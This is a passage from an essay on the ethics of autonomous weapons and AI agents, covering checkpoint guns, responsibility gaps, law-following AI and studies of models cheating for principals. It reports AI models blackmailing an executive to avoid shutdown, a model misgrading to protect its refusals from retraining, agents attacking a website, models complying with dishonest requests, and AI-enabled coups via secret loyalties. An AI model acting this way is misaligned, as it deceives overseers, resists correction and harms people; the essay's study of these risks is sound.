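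Müller would often leave judgments of proportionality to the commander, who might choose an area of ocean that she has good reason to believe contains only enemy warships, and let the robot attack whatever it finds there. The robot then doesn't have to judge proportionality, as long as no fishing boat enters the area afterwards. This approach wouldn't work at a checkpoint, because the road is kept open for civilians.

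He also argues that a ban would be hard to write, since autonomy comes in degrees and negotiators would have to agree on which systems counted as killer robots. His own proposal faces the same difficulty, because regulators would have to decide which systems the special standards covered. Those standards would also depend on good tests, and a state that wants to deploy a gun quickly may not want to pay for the tens of thousands of trials needed to rule out rare mistakes.

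### Which soldier to compare the machine with

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, which Sparrow argues is the wrong standard. Nobody could excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake. It is reasonable to demand this of soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they are free to comply. He thinks using a machine that nobody can reasonably expect to comply is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

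But a commander has to post soldiers or a machine at the checkpoint, or close the road. If she knows that frightened conscripts will shoot several families a year, rejecting a safer machine because it is imperfect does not protect those families. Demanding perfection is more useful for judging a soldier after a shooting than for deciding who or what to post there. Heller notes that even Christof Heyns, who recommended a moratorium on autonomous weapons, accepted that states might be obliged to use robots if the robots could comply with the law better than people.

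Supporters of armed drones sometimes appeal to what civilians prefer. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas would rather face drone strikes than operations by the Pakistani army, which do more damage. He replies that a choice between two threats is not meaningful consent. That is a good objection to treating the preference as permission, but the preference may still be good evidence about which threat is worse.

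Comparing the machine with soldiers also requires a decision about which soldiers. These figures are invented:

| Who or what controls the gun | Harmless cars shot per 100,000 |
|---|---:|
| Average soldier at the roadside | 20 |
| Autonomous gun | 10 |
| One of the army's best soldiers | 6 |
| Average soldier in a bunker, using the gun's cameras | 5 |

With these numbers, a supporter can truthfully say that the autonomous gun would halve the deaths, and an opponent that it would double them. The soldier in the bunker is often a realistic alternative to the gun, but the best soldier rarely is, because few armies could staff two hundred checkpoints with their best soldiers.

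A soldier who operates a gun by remote control can have most of the advantages that Arkin claims for robots. She can use the same sensors, and she doesn't have to shoot to save her own life. An autonomous gun adds speed and freedom from anger, boredom and tiredness. Sparrow adds that armies may want autonomy because enemies can attack the communications that remote control depends on, and because drone operators have accidents when doing work that is tiring and mostly dull. At a checkpoint, a buried cable would solve much of the communications problem. Arkin also warns that killing from a distance, as a remote operator does, can make people less aware that they are killing human beings.

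### Idealised humans and idealised machines

Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a soldier could recognise that she was afraid and the children were playing, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that a machine may be better at telling toy guns from real ones, and at understanding the mother if she shouts in a foreign language. He concedes that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing.

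Heller then describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a fatal mistake. In his view, critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his feelings. He cites psychological research suggesting that soldiers in danger rely heavily on quick, intuitive judgements, which are prone to biases such as racial stereotyping.

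Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares flawed people with an ideal machine, and they call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They trace two of his figures to companies that sell the technology. One is an accuracy of 94.78% at classifying photographs of consumer goods. The other, a certainty of nearly 95% in recognising some weapons, comes from a promotional video for a system designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure comes from conditions much like a battlefield. Even if a checkpoint gun were 95% accurate with harmless cars, it would misclassify 50 in every 1,000 of them.

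Both criticisms seem right. The useful comparison is between the exhausted recruit and a real autonomous gun on a dusty road, and neither side has figures comparing the two.

Schwarz and Renic also argue that autonomous weapons change what the people around them do. This argument would hold even if the machines became accurate. They describe Project Maven, an American system that sifts through large amounts of data and suggests targets. A person still approves each target, but may have to approve as many as 80 in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Because a person makes the final decision, Maven is evidence about hurried human control and only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Heller could use it too, since he also doubts that human supervision is a good safeguard. Maven does suggest that armies value such systems partly for the number of targets they produce.

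A lower error rate can still lead to more deaths if the number of attacks rises. An army that makes 100 attacks and gets 10% of them wrong makes 10 wrongful attacks. If a new system halves the error rate but the army makes 300 attacks, 15 of them will be wrongful. Heller's case mostly concerns how well each attack complies with the law, while Schwarz and Renic also worry about what happens to war as a whole. At one checkpoint, traffic limits the number of decisions, but an army that no longer needed soldiers to guard its checkpoints could set up many more of them.

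### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could study whether an autonomous gun or a soldier shoots fewer harmless drivers by sending the same cars past both in simulated attacks. They could study whether armies with autonomous weapons attack more often by comparing units before and after they receive the weapons. Arkin's claim about the causes of war crimes is also empirical, although investigators can rarely be sure what a soldier felt when he fired.

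Evidence could also show whether armies would accept the losses that Arkin's argument requires. A commander might set the governor's threshold at 99% in peacetime and lower it to 60% after bombers had destroyed three guns. The program would enforce either threshold equally well, so records of how commanders changed their settings during a war would be better evidence for judging this part of the argument than a demonstration of the software.

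Even if measurements led Heller and Sparrow to agree on how many civilians each guard would kill, they could still disagree about whether a state may use a machine that it knows will sometimes kill unlawfully. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might be more reliable than people in some settings, but he still supports prohibiting them because he thinks using them disrespects the humanity of the people they kill.

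## How conscience and fear of punishment restrain human agents

The emotions that Arkin would leave out of his robots can lead a soldier to commit a crime, but conscience and fear of punishment can also stop him. If an officer orders him to shoot at every car that approaches a checkpoint after dark, he may refuse because he can't bear to kill a family, or because he thinks a court might send him to prison. An autonomous gun has neither reason to refuse, so it will fire unless someone has built in a restraint such as Arkin's ethical governor.

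A guard who takes a bribe and a soldier who refuses to join a massacre both put their own motives ahead of their superiors' wishes. If an army could train its soldiers to want only what their commanders wanted, it would eliminate both the bribery and the refusals.

### Agents with something to lose

The condition for taking a bribe also applies to a soldier given a criminal order. He obeys if refusing would harm him more than his guilt and the punishment he expects for obeying combined. When patrol commanders in Afghanistan told new soldiers to shoot prisoners, refusing could have ended a career, while punishment for obeying must have seemed remote. A state can encourage soldiers to refuse such orders by protecting those who refuse and prosecuting those who obey.

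The threat of prosecution deters only people who care what happens to them, so it could not have deterred the Germanwings co-pilot. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument about armed robots in *Losing Humanity* (2012). A court cannot punish a robot, and Human Rights Watch considers it difficult and arguably unfair to punish the commander, programmer or manufacturer instead, so the law would do little to deter crimes involving these robots.

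A designer could try to give the machine something to lose. If it valued staying switched on, its owner could threaten to switch it off. But it would then have a motive to interfere with anyone who might carry out the threat. In Anthropic's simulated company, AI models blackmailed an executive who might have switched them off.

Courts can still punish the people who use a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is a weak safeguard in government, where the law often shields officials and the state from lawsuits. They imagine a prison warden who is angry at a prisoner for being disrespectful and forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects the prisoner's eyesight. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's sight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages.

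If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue. The statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff believed the note, and in this example the state itself is immune. This is one form of responsibility gap, and it also removes the threat of a lawsuit, which might have deterred a human warden. Legislators could close this gap by making the state liable for what its AI agents do. The state would then have a financial reason to choose its agents carefully, though the AI warden still wouldn't fear punishment.

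### Soldiers who stopped shooting

Rulers need other people to carry out their violence. On 26 February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on protesters in Petrograd, the Russian capital, and killed dozens. That night some of them agreed not to do it again, and the next morning they refused to go out against the crowds and killed their commander. Other regiments joined them, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had stopped obeying the government. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days.

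Conscience was probably only part of the reason the soldiers mutinied. They were also tired of the war. Once they had mutinied, they could expect execution if the government survived, so they had a strong interest in getting other regiments to join them. Self-interest, which usually keeps soldiers obedient, then helped the mutiny spread.

Human Rights Watch argues that robots without emotions would free repressive rulers from the fear that their troops might turn on them. It regards compassion as an important check on killing, because people are more reluctant to hurt someone they identify with. It also warns that leaders might go to war more readily if their own soldiers weren't at risk. This second restraint depends on the leader's fear of the public reaction to casualties, not on soldiers refusing orders.

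Refusals don't always save lives. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his army into the city, where it and other units killed hundreds of people or more. A ruler can survive a refusal by finding replacements, but the Russian government ran out of them because so many soldiers refused at the same time.

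### Coups that need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without winning over many soldiers or officials. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them and wait for an army or a ministry to install it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover and carry out cyberattacks.

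O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about losing this safeguard. An aspiring dictator needs the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and some of their members may refuse to obey him. Workers elsewhere can resist too, which makes seizing a modern economy less profitable. AI agents loyal to him could weaken both obstacles.

These are forecasts about machines more capable and more widely used than today's. A government can already use AI to sort records or find weaknesses in computer networks, but it still needs people to arrest members of parliament. But it wouldn't have to replace all of those people. If a ruler needs 10,000 willing soldiers and can find only 6,000, machines that do the work of the other 4,000 would be enough.

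Coups have also usually depended on soldiers with ambitions. A general can't launch one with machines that refuse illegal orders, so an army partly made up of such machines might be safer than an ordinary one. Whether AI makes coups easier depends heavily on which orders the machines will refuse, and from whom.

### What an AI henchman would do

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term *AI henchman* for an agent that will break the law for its principal. A good henchman still obeys the law whenever breaking it would cause its principal more trouble than it was worth, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. They compare it to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it, although the henchman cares about the consequences for its principal.

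For a criminal, an autonomous machine could be better than a human accomplice. It wouldn't betray the criminal in exchange for a shorter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory before investigators arrived. It wouldn't act on impulse. It might also hide its crimes from the criminal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

One of their two fictional examples is set in 2028. An AI agent poses as a cryptocurrency enthusiast in an online group, where a 16-year-old boy shows off a $1,000 investment now worth over $100,000. The agent identifies him, collects the names of his relatives and classmates, and makes fake pornography of him. It threatens to send them the images unless he hands over 90% of his holdings within a day. He pays, and the agent passes the money to the criminals who had told it to find people with recent gains and extort them.

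The second example is set in 2032, when an American president is losing an election campaign. She secretly uses an AI adviser to order a team of military AI agents that specialise in cyber operations to assassinate her opponent. Soldiers who carried out such an order would be committing murder, even if the courts ruled that the president was immune from prosecution. They might refuse for that reason, or out of horror. Henchmen would have neither motive, and would consider only whether the killing was in the president's interest.

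O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who wants to cross that limit. Most people would be appalled if their agent seriously harmed somebody for them, but many might not mind if it cut a few corners. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that AI agents will increase crime overall; whether they do will depend on how companies design the agents and how governments regulate them.

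### Paying people and machines to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how readily people and language models would cheat for someone else. In their game, a player sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one, earning as many cents as the number reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

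The experiments began with principals who gave orders to simple programs. Among 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The honest share fell to about 75% when participants had to tell a program which number to report for each roll, and to about half when they trained the program by choosing a set of examples, some of them dishonest. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among those who did. The dial lets a principal benefit from cheating without telling anyone to cheat, so delegating this way may weaken the principal's conscience as well as removing the agent's.

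Next, 390 principals each wrote two sets of instructions in ordinary language, one for a person and one for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that principals asked the chatbot to cheat more. The researchers then gave four sets of instructions to each of 975 other people, who served as human agents, without telling them whether the instructions were written for a person or a chatbot.

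The researchers paid the human agents to comply. For one of the four sets, chosen at random, an agent earned five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Suppose the principal wanted a six every time. An obedient agent would earn 50 cents if the researchers picked that set. An honest agent would earn only 10, because just two of the real rolls were sixes. Refusing therefore had a one in four chance of costing the agent 40 cents, which averages out to 10 cents.

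Many human agents refused when principals asked for full cheating. They complied 42% of the time, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Both followed honest instructions in over 96% of cases. The gap in cheating remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received those meant for people, so the wording didn't cause it.

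The researchers also gave four models the full-cheating requests that principals had written for machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

The game didn't punish agents for cheating, so fear of punishment can't explain why human agents refused to cheat. Köbis and colleagues think that cheating troubles people morally in a way that it doesn't trouble machines. That is the most natural explanation, though some human agents may have misunderstood what the principal wanted. It is also easier for people to follow their conscience when doing so costs them only 10 cents.

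In another test of delegation, principals saw how agents had reported earlier die rolls before choosing among them. Principals preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. This gives some support to the prediction that people would buy henchmen, at least when the only wrongdoing is overstating a die roll.

### Adding a conscience in one sentence

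The researchers then tried to make the models refuse by adding a short message, called a guardrail. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another was a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system prompt, which a company writes and users can't see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

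Of the six combinations, the strict ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. The three newer models still cheated in most cases with the other five, but GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six. Köbis and colleagues don't know why GPT-4 was easier to restrain, but suggest developers may have trained later models more heavily to please users.

This shows that a restraint can work without guilt or fear, but also that it can be fragile. Someone who wants a model to cheat has no reason to end the request by forbidding cheating, and a company that adds the ban automatically has to anticipate each kind of cheating. A general message that the company could use everywhere would be far more practical, but it worked less well.

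### Cheating on a tax

The team repeated the study with a tax, because reporting a false die roll in a researcher's game hardly harms anyone. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. After the team excluded suspected bots and unusable instructions, 695 principals remained, and 869 people acted as human agents. This time, principals intended machine agents to declare slightly less of the income than human agents, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

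Human agents again complied with requests for full cheating much less often than machines did, but the full results are less flattering to them:

| When the principal wanted to declare nothing | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

People and machines were fully honest equally often, but people were more likely to compromise, cheating the Red Cross of only some of the money when the principal had wanted to keep all of it. A compromise still limits the damage, as when a soldier who won't disobey an order to fire shoots over people's heads. But nearly two thirds of these responses involved some cheating, so the study doesn't prove that people refuse to cheat.

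The models also complied less often in the tax task than in the die-roll game. Köbis and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious about tax evasion because it is a more familiar wrong. If so, a model might refuse an order to kill prisoners far more often than an order to overstate a die roll, and we can infer little about murder from the 98% figure. Guardrails generally helped in the tax task, except for the task-specific reminder in the system prompt. The strict ban at the end of the user's instructions was again the most effective.

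The developers have since replaced all four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Not all newer models refuse, though. DeepSeek V4, for example, covered up the founder's payment in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues. Other recent evidence shows restraint, such as the agent that declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. These tests differ too much from the die-roll game to show whether models in general have become more or less willing to cheat for a principal.

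### How often people obey

The human agents in these experiments were at home and unsupervised. By contrast, in the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, which began at Yale University in 1961, an experimenter in the same room told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor, but 26 of the 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

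Milgram's variations on his obedience experiment suggest that people refuse more readily when others refuse and when they would have to do the harm themselves. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real participants continued to the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 continued to the end. The second result may be a warning about delegating decisions to machines, because a person who only starts or supervises a system is in a similar position to the participant who helped.

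Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) re-examined the archive of Milgram's experiments and found that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. Milgram's figures may therefore exaggerate how readily people will hurt someone, though they still show how strongly pressure from an authority and other people's example can affect behaviour.

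In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men, received orders on 13 July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów in occupied Poland, apart from men fit for forced labour. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out or avoided shooting during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot kept going until they had killed about 1,500 people.

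Fear of punishment can't explain why they obeyed, because Trapp had offered to excuse them. Browning also reports that in decades of post-war trials, defence lawyers never documented a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He attributes much of the killing to conformity, because a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak. The historian Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued that the men killed mainly because they hated Jews. On either account, the men's ability to make their own choices did not protect most of the victims.

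Conscience restrains people unreliably, and least reliably when everyone nearby is obeying. It may still be worth having, because a ruler can't predict who will refuse, and one refusal can lead to others, as Milgram's experiment with the two defiant actors shows. Enough men refused in Petrograd to bring down a government, although the few refusals at Józefów did not stop the killing.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

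O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, meaning AI agents designed to refuse to break the law even when their principals want them to. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. A more capable agent could find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

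Such an agent might refuse more reliably than a person because it would have no career to protect and no comrades who might call it a coward. If it refused an order to shoot prisoners on one patrol, identical copies would probably refuse the same order on every other patrol. An aspiring dictator who relied on them might find that his entire force refused to obey him.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent can be designed to act like a person who treats the law as a standard for their conduct rather than as a list of penalties, a distinction they borrow from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In their view, the agent would not need to feel guilt or have any other mental state. They would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

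O'Keefe and colleagues want the strictest requirements to apply in government. Before an agency could use an AI agent in a high-stakes role, it would have to show that the agent follows the law. They compare this with the rules that keep many people with criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. Governments could also require technical measures that stop AI henchmen from running on large computing systems. Banning governments from using AI agents would be simpler, but O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a ban because the public would lose the benefits of faster and cheaper services.

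It may be difficult to show that an agent follows the law. Some models behave better when they treat a situation as a test, and an agent with a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to pass. The proposal would also do little for a simple checkpoint gun, which can't interpret laws. Its designers would have to translate the law into conditions, as Arkin did, and anticipate which orders it should refuse.

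### Who decides, and who can remove the restraint

O'Keefe and colleagues would start with core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow and whether it may sometimes risk breaking the law. They prefer the law to a developer's own values because elected legislatures make the law in a democracy, which gives it more legitimacy.

A law-following agent can refuse an order because it is illegal, but a dictator who controls the legislature can legalise the order before giving it. The agent would then have no ground to refuse unless its designers had also told it to respect something the dictator couldn't change, such as an earlier constitution or international law. A soldier with a conscience can refuse to do something monstrous even if it is legal. He can also refuse a proper order because he is prejudiced or mistaken, which is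 one reason to prefer agents that follow the law.

The legality of many orders is unclear. An army could hardly use an agent that refused every such order, but if the agent accepted whatever the government's lawyers told it, those lawyers would decide what it refused. For example, an agent that relied on the lawyers who edited the Australian patrols' reports might have considered the killings in Afghanistan lawful.

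A ruler who wants soldiers to stop refusing orders has to persuade, frighten or replace thousands of people, and some of them will reveal what he is doing. With an AI system, he may need only the few engineers who can retrain the model, or permission to buy a different one. If the restraint is a sentence in a prompt, one person can delete it. Every copy would then obey, so somebody could cause this correlated failure on purpose.

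A state could divide this power, much as Arkin's governor requires two people to approve an override. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. A court or legislature might also have to approve changes to which orders military systems refuse. Such rules would restore some of the old protection, because a ruler would again need the cooperation of people who could say no. But he would have far fewer people to threaten or bribe than he would in an army.

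Developers could instead train the machine to protect its own restraint, and something like this may already have happened by accident. In the grading experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong grades far more often when correct ones would have helped developers to train ethical refusals out of models. Such a model would be hard for a dictator's engineers to corrupt, but also hard for an honest government's engineers to correct if it were refusing lawful orders by mistake, and they might not find out that it was misleading them.

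## Whether blame and motive count as well as harm

Suppose engineers overcame these difficulties and built an autonomous gun for the checkpoint that would not carry out criminal orders. Nobody could secretly remove this safeguard, and in trials the gun shot half as many harmless drivers as the average soldier did. An army that cared only about the number of deaths would install it. Some philosophers would still object that nobody could be held responsible for the remaining deaths, or that a machine should not decide who dies.

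In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins call an objection to these weapons deontological if it would hold even when the weapons gave the best results, achieving a just cause with the fewest deaths on all sides. Complaints about bad sensors are not deontological, because better sensors would resolve them.

### Who answers for the machine's crime

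In 2007 Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. When the aircraft does it, the only candidates for blame are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the aircraft itself. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame any of them.

Sparrow argued that an army may not wage war unless someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and that nobody can answer for deaths caused by a machine that learns from experience. The programmers could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys, because the machine departed from the mission she ordered. Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer or have its desires frustrated. A machine like that would probably be a full moral agent, and sending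 it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow therefore concluded that armies may not use such weapons.

This is the responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004 for systems that adapt to their surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. Sparrow's version covers only machines that can weigh reasons and choose some of their own goals, as a teenager can, but not well enough to take the blame themselves. He wrote in 2016 that some of the weapons then being developed would probably lack this ability.

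The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes building military robots that respond appropriately when people blame them. Blame might then be a useful way to correct a robot, but a robot doesn't deserve blame just because it behaves better afterwards.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who also have too little judgement to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison weakens his argument. Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa that abducted and armed children, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and walks away is responsible if the learner crashes. Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist, for instance when two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents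 could not have foreseen. But an army that arms a machine has prepared it to kill, so the army can be held responsible.

Their reply seems right. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face in 2026, but it would be odd to conclude that the company running them had no responsibility for the attack.

### Malfunctions for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can still cause harm that is nobody's fault, and they use a bridge as an example. If a bridge meant for five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough could have done more good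 elsewhere.

They use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable a system ought to be, given what it costs, what good it does and who bears the risk. For some products, a single failure is very weak evidence that the product falls short of this level. Suppose regulators decide that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient who hallucinates doesn't show that the drug is worse than it should be. The manufacturer may owe him compensation but still have been right to sell the drug.

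A weapon could have a tolerance level too. If the level were set at one noncombatant attacked for every 100 combatants, and the weapon met it, Simpson and Müller would say nobody was to blame for those noncombatants' deaths. The deaths would still be tragic and would still infringe the victims' rights.

The obvious reply is that bridge users accept a small risk in return for a way across the river, while civilians in a war never agreed to the gun. To decide when such a risk is fair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

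| Policy | Resulting risks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---:|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a few to protect the rest | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the others | 11 |
| Protect everyone unequally | 1 in 1 million for 10 million people, none for the others | 10 |

Raising a million people's risk fivefold for other people's benefit saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is unfair to the million. Protecting everyone unequally is much easier to defend, because each person is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could do this. The army's own soldiers would no longer be in danger, and the other country's civilians would be in less danger than from an all-human army. An army may therefore use the weapons only if they reduce the risk to those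 civilians and keep it as low as the technology allows.

These conditions are stricter than they look, because a lower average can hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless cars have bad brakes. A soldier shoots 20 of the 100,000 at random, so each driver with bad brakes has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being shot. The gun shoots only ten, but all ten have bad brakes, so the risk rises to 1 in 100 for drivers with bad brakes and falls to zero for the rest. A real soldier would probably also shoot more of the cars that fail to slow down, which would narrow the difference. But an army that wanted to meet Simpson and Müller's conditions would have to know whom its gun shot by mistake as well as how often.

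Simpson and Müller conclude that governments have a duty to test and license these weapons, and that officials who fail to regulate them share the blame for the deaths that follow. But the people at risk can't vote for the regulator. Voters will demand that a bridge they use is safe, but they may care less about a gun their army has installed on a road in another country. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account. Well-governed states might need the same supervision, because they too could be lenient when the victims are foreigners.

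### The commander's share

Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that the military already has a way to assign blame for what autonomous weapons do. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, and their commanders are responsible for making sure they can do so lawfully, so responsibility for killing in war is always shared.

His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three other soldiers left their post to carry out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form from the combat stress team, he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. The army had given him a waiver to enlist despite his criminal record.

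Green's superiors had ignored the warnings. That did not lessen his guilt, but Schieman thinks they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. A commander who deploys a gun that can't tell a family from an attacker is negligent in much the same way. The law partly supports this. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops, and the standard named after him covers what a commander should have known as well as what he did know.

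Commanders also have some experience with weapons that choose their own targets. The US Navy's Captor, a sea mine introduced in the late 1970s, detected Soviet submarines by sound and launched torpedoes at them. It could have mistaken another vessel for a submarine, so commanders were responsible for laying it only where few civilian ships passed and only when hostilities justified it. For more sophisticated weapons, Schieman recommends the kind of caution found in laws that bar teenagers from doing things many of them could do competently.

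Green's case involved a murderer who could be convicted, as well as a negligent chain of command. If an autonomous gun kills a family, a court can usually find negligence at most, which may seem too little to the relatives. But no murderer has escaped punishment unless somebody used the gun to commit murder.

Schieman's answer is less convincing when a gun has a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. He recognises that commanders may find it unfair to take the blame for a machine's choices, and is inclined to say "so much the worse for fairness". But the Yamashita standard depends on what a commander should have known, and she could not have known about this fault. Compensating the victims without blaming her, as Simpson and Müller's account allows, seems more reasonable. The responsibility gap is a good reason to decide, before deploying a weapon, who will answer for it and who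 will compensate the victims, but a weaker reason to ban it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions should act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't do this. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Their objection would hold even if someone could be held responsible for every death.

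Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes an example from Purves and his colleagues about a sociopathic soldier. The soldier is indifferent to other people's suffering, though not sadistic. He joins the army of a country that is defending itself, perhaps because he likes following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers without breaking any of the rules that protect civilians. Purves and his colleagues think anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

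Suppose a sniper sees a uniformed enemy loading a mortar aimed at a village. He has orders to shoot, and he also hates the man's nation and has been hoping to kill one of its soldiers. The target is lawful, and the shot protects the villagers. It would be absurd to tell the sniper to wait until his hatred eased while the enemy kept loading. If a terrible motive doesn't make this killing wrong, it is hard to see why a machine's lack of motive would.

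Purves and his co-authors could reply that motive changes what an act is. They use the example of giving Mary flowers, which is generous if the aim is to cheer her up and spiteful if it is to make her boyfriend jealous. But much of a gift's value comes from the attitude behind it, whereas a drowning man is just as safe if his rescuer only wanted a reward. The sniper's shot is more like the rescue, at least for the villagers.

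A soldier's hatred of the enemy matters to his commander because it is evidence about whom he might harm later, such as the next enemy soldier who surrenders. A machine has no motives, so the commander would have to rely on testing how it responds to people who surrender.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, acknowledge that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Dombrovszki adds that traditional just war theory requires the leaders who start a war to have a right intention, but he doubts that it requires this of every soldier.

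### Weapons and self-driving cars

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also worried that their argument would condemn self-driving cars. A car whose brakes fail may have to hit either one pedestrian or five, and it can't choose for the right reasons any more than an autonomous weapon can. They replied that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that a car will rarely have to make such a choice, while a weapon makes lethal decisions as its normal work.

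If a machine wrongs people by deciding whether they live, a self-driving car does so however rarely it makes that decision. Purpose is a more plausible reason than frequency to judge cars and weapons differently, since a car that kills someone has failed, while a weapon that does so may have done what its owner wanted. But a weapon can also have a good purpose, such as defending a town, so this difference depends partly on the war. Purves and his co-authors were prepared to accept that no autonomous system might be fit to make such decisions. Acting on that conclusion would lead to many avoidable deaths if self-driving cars turned out to kill far fewer people than human drivers do.

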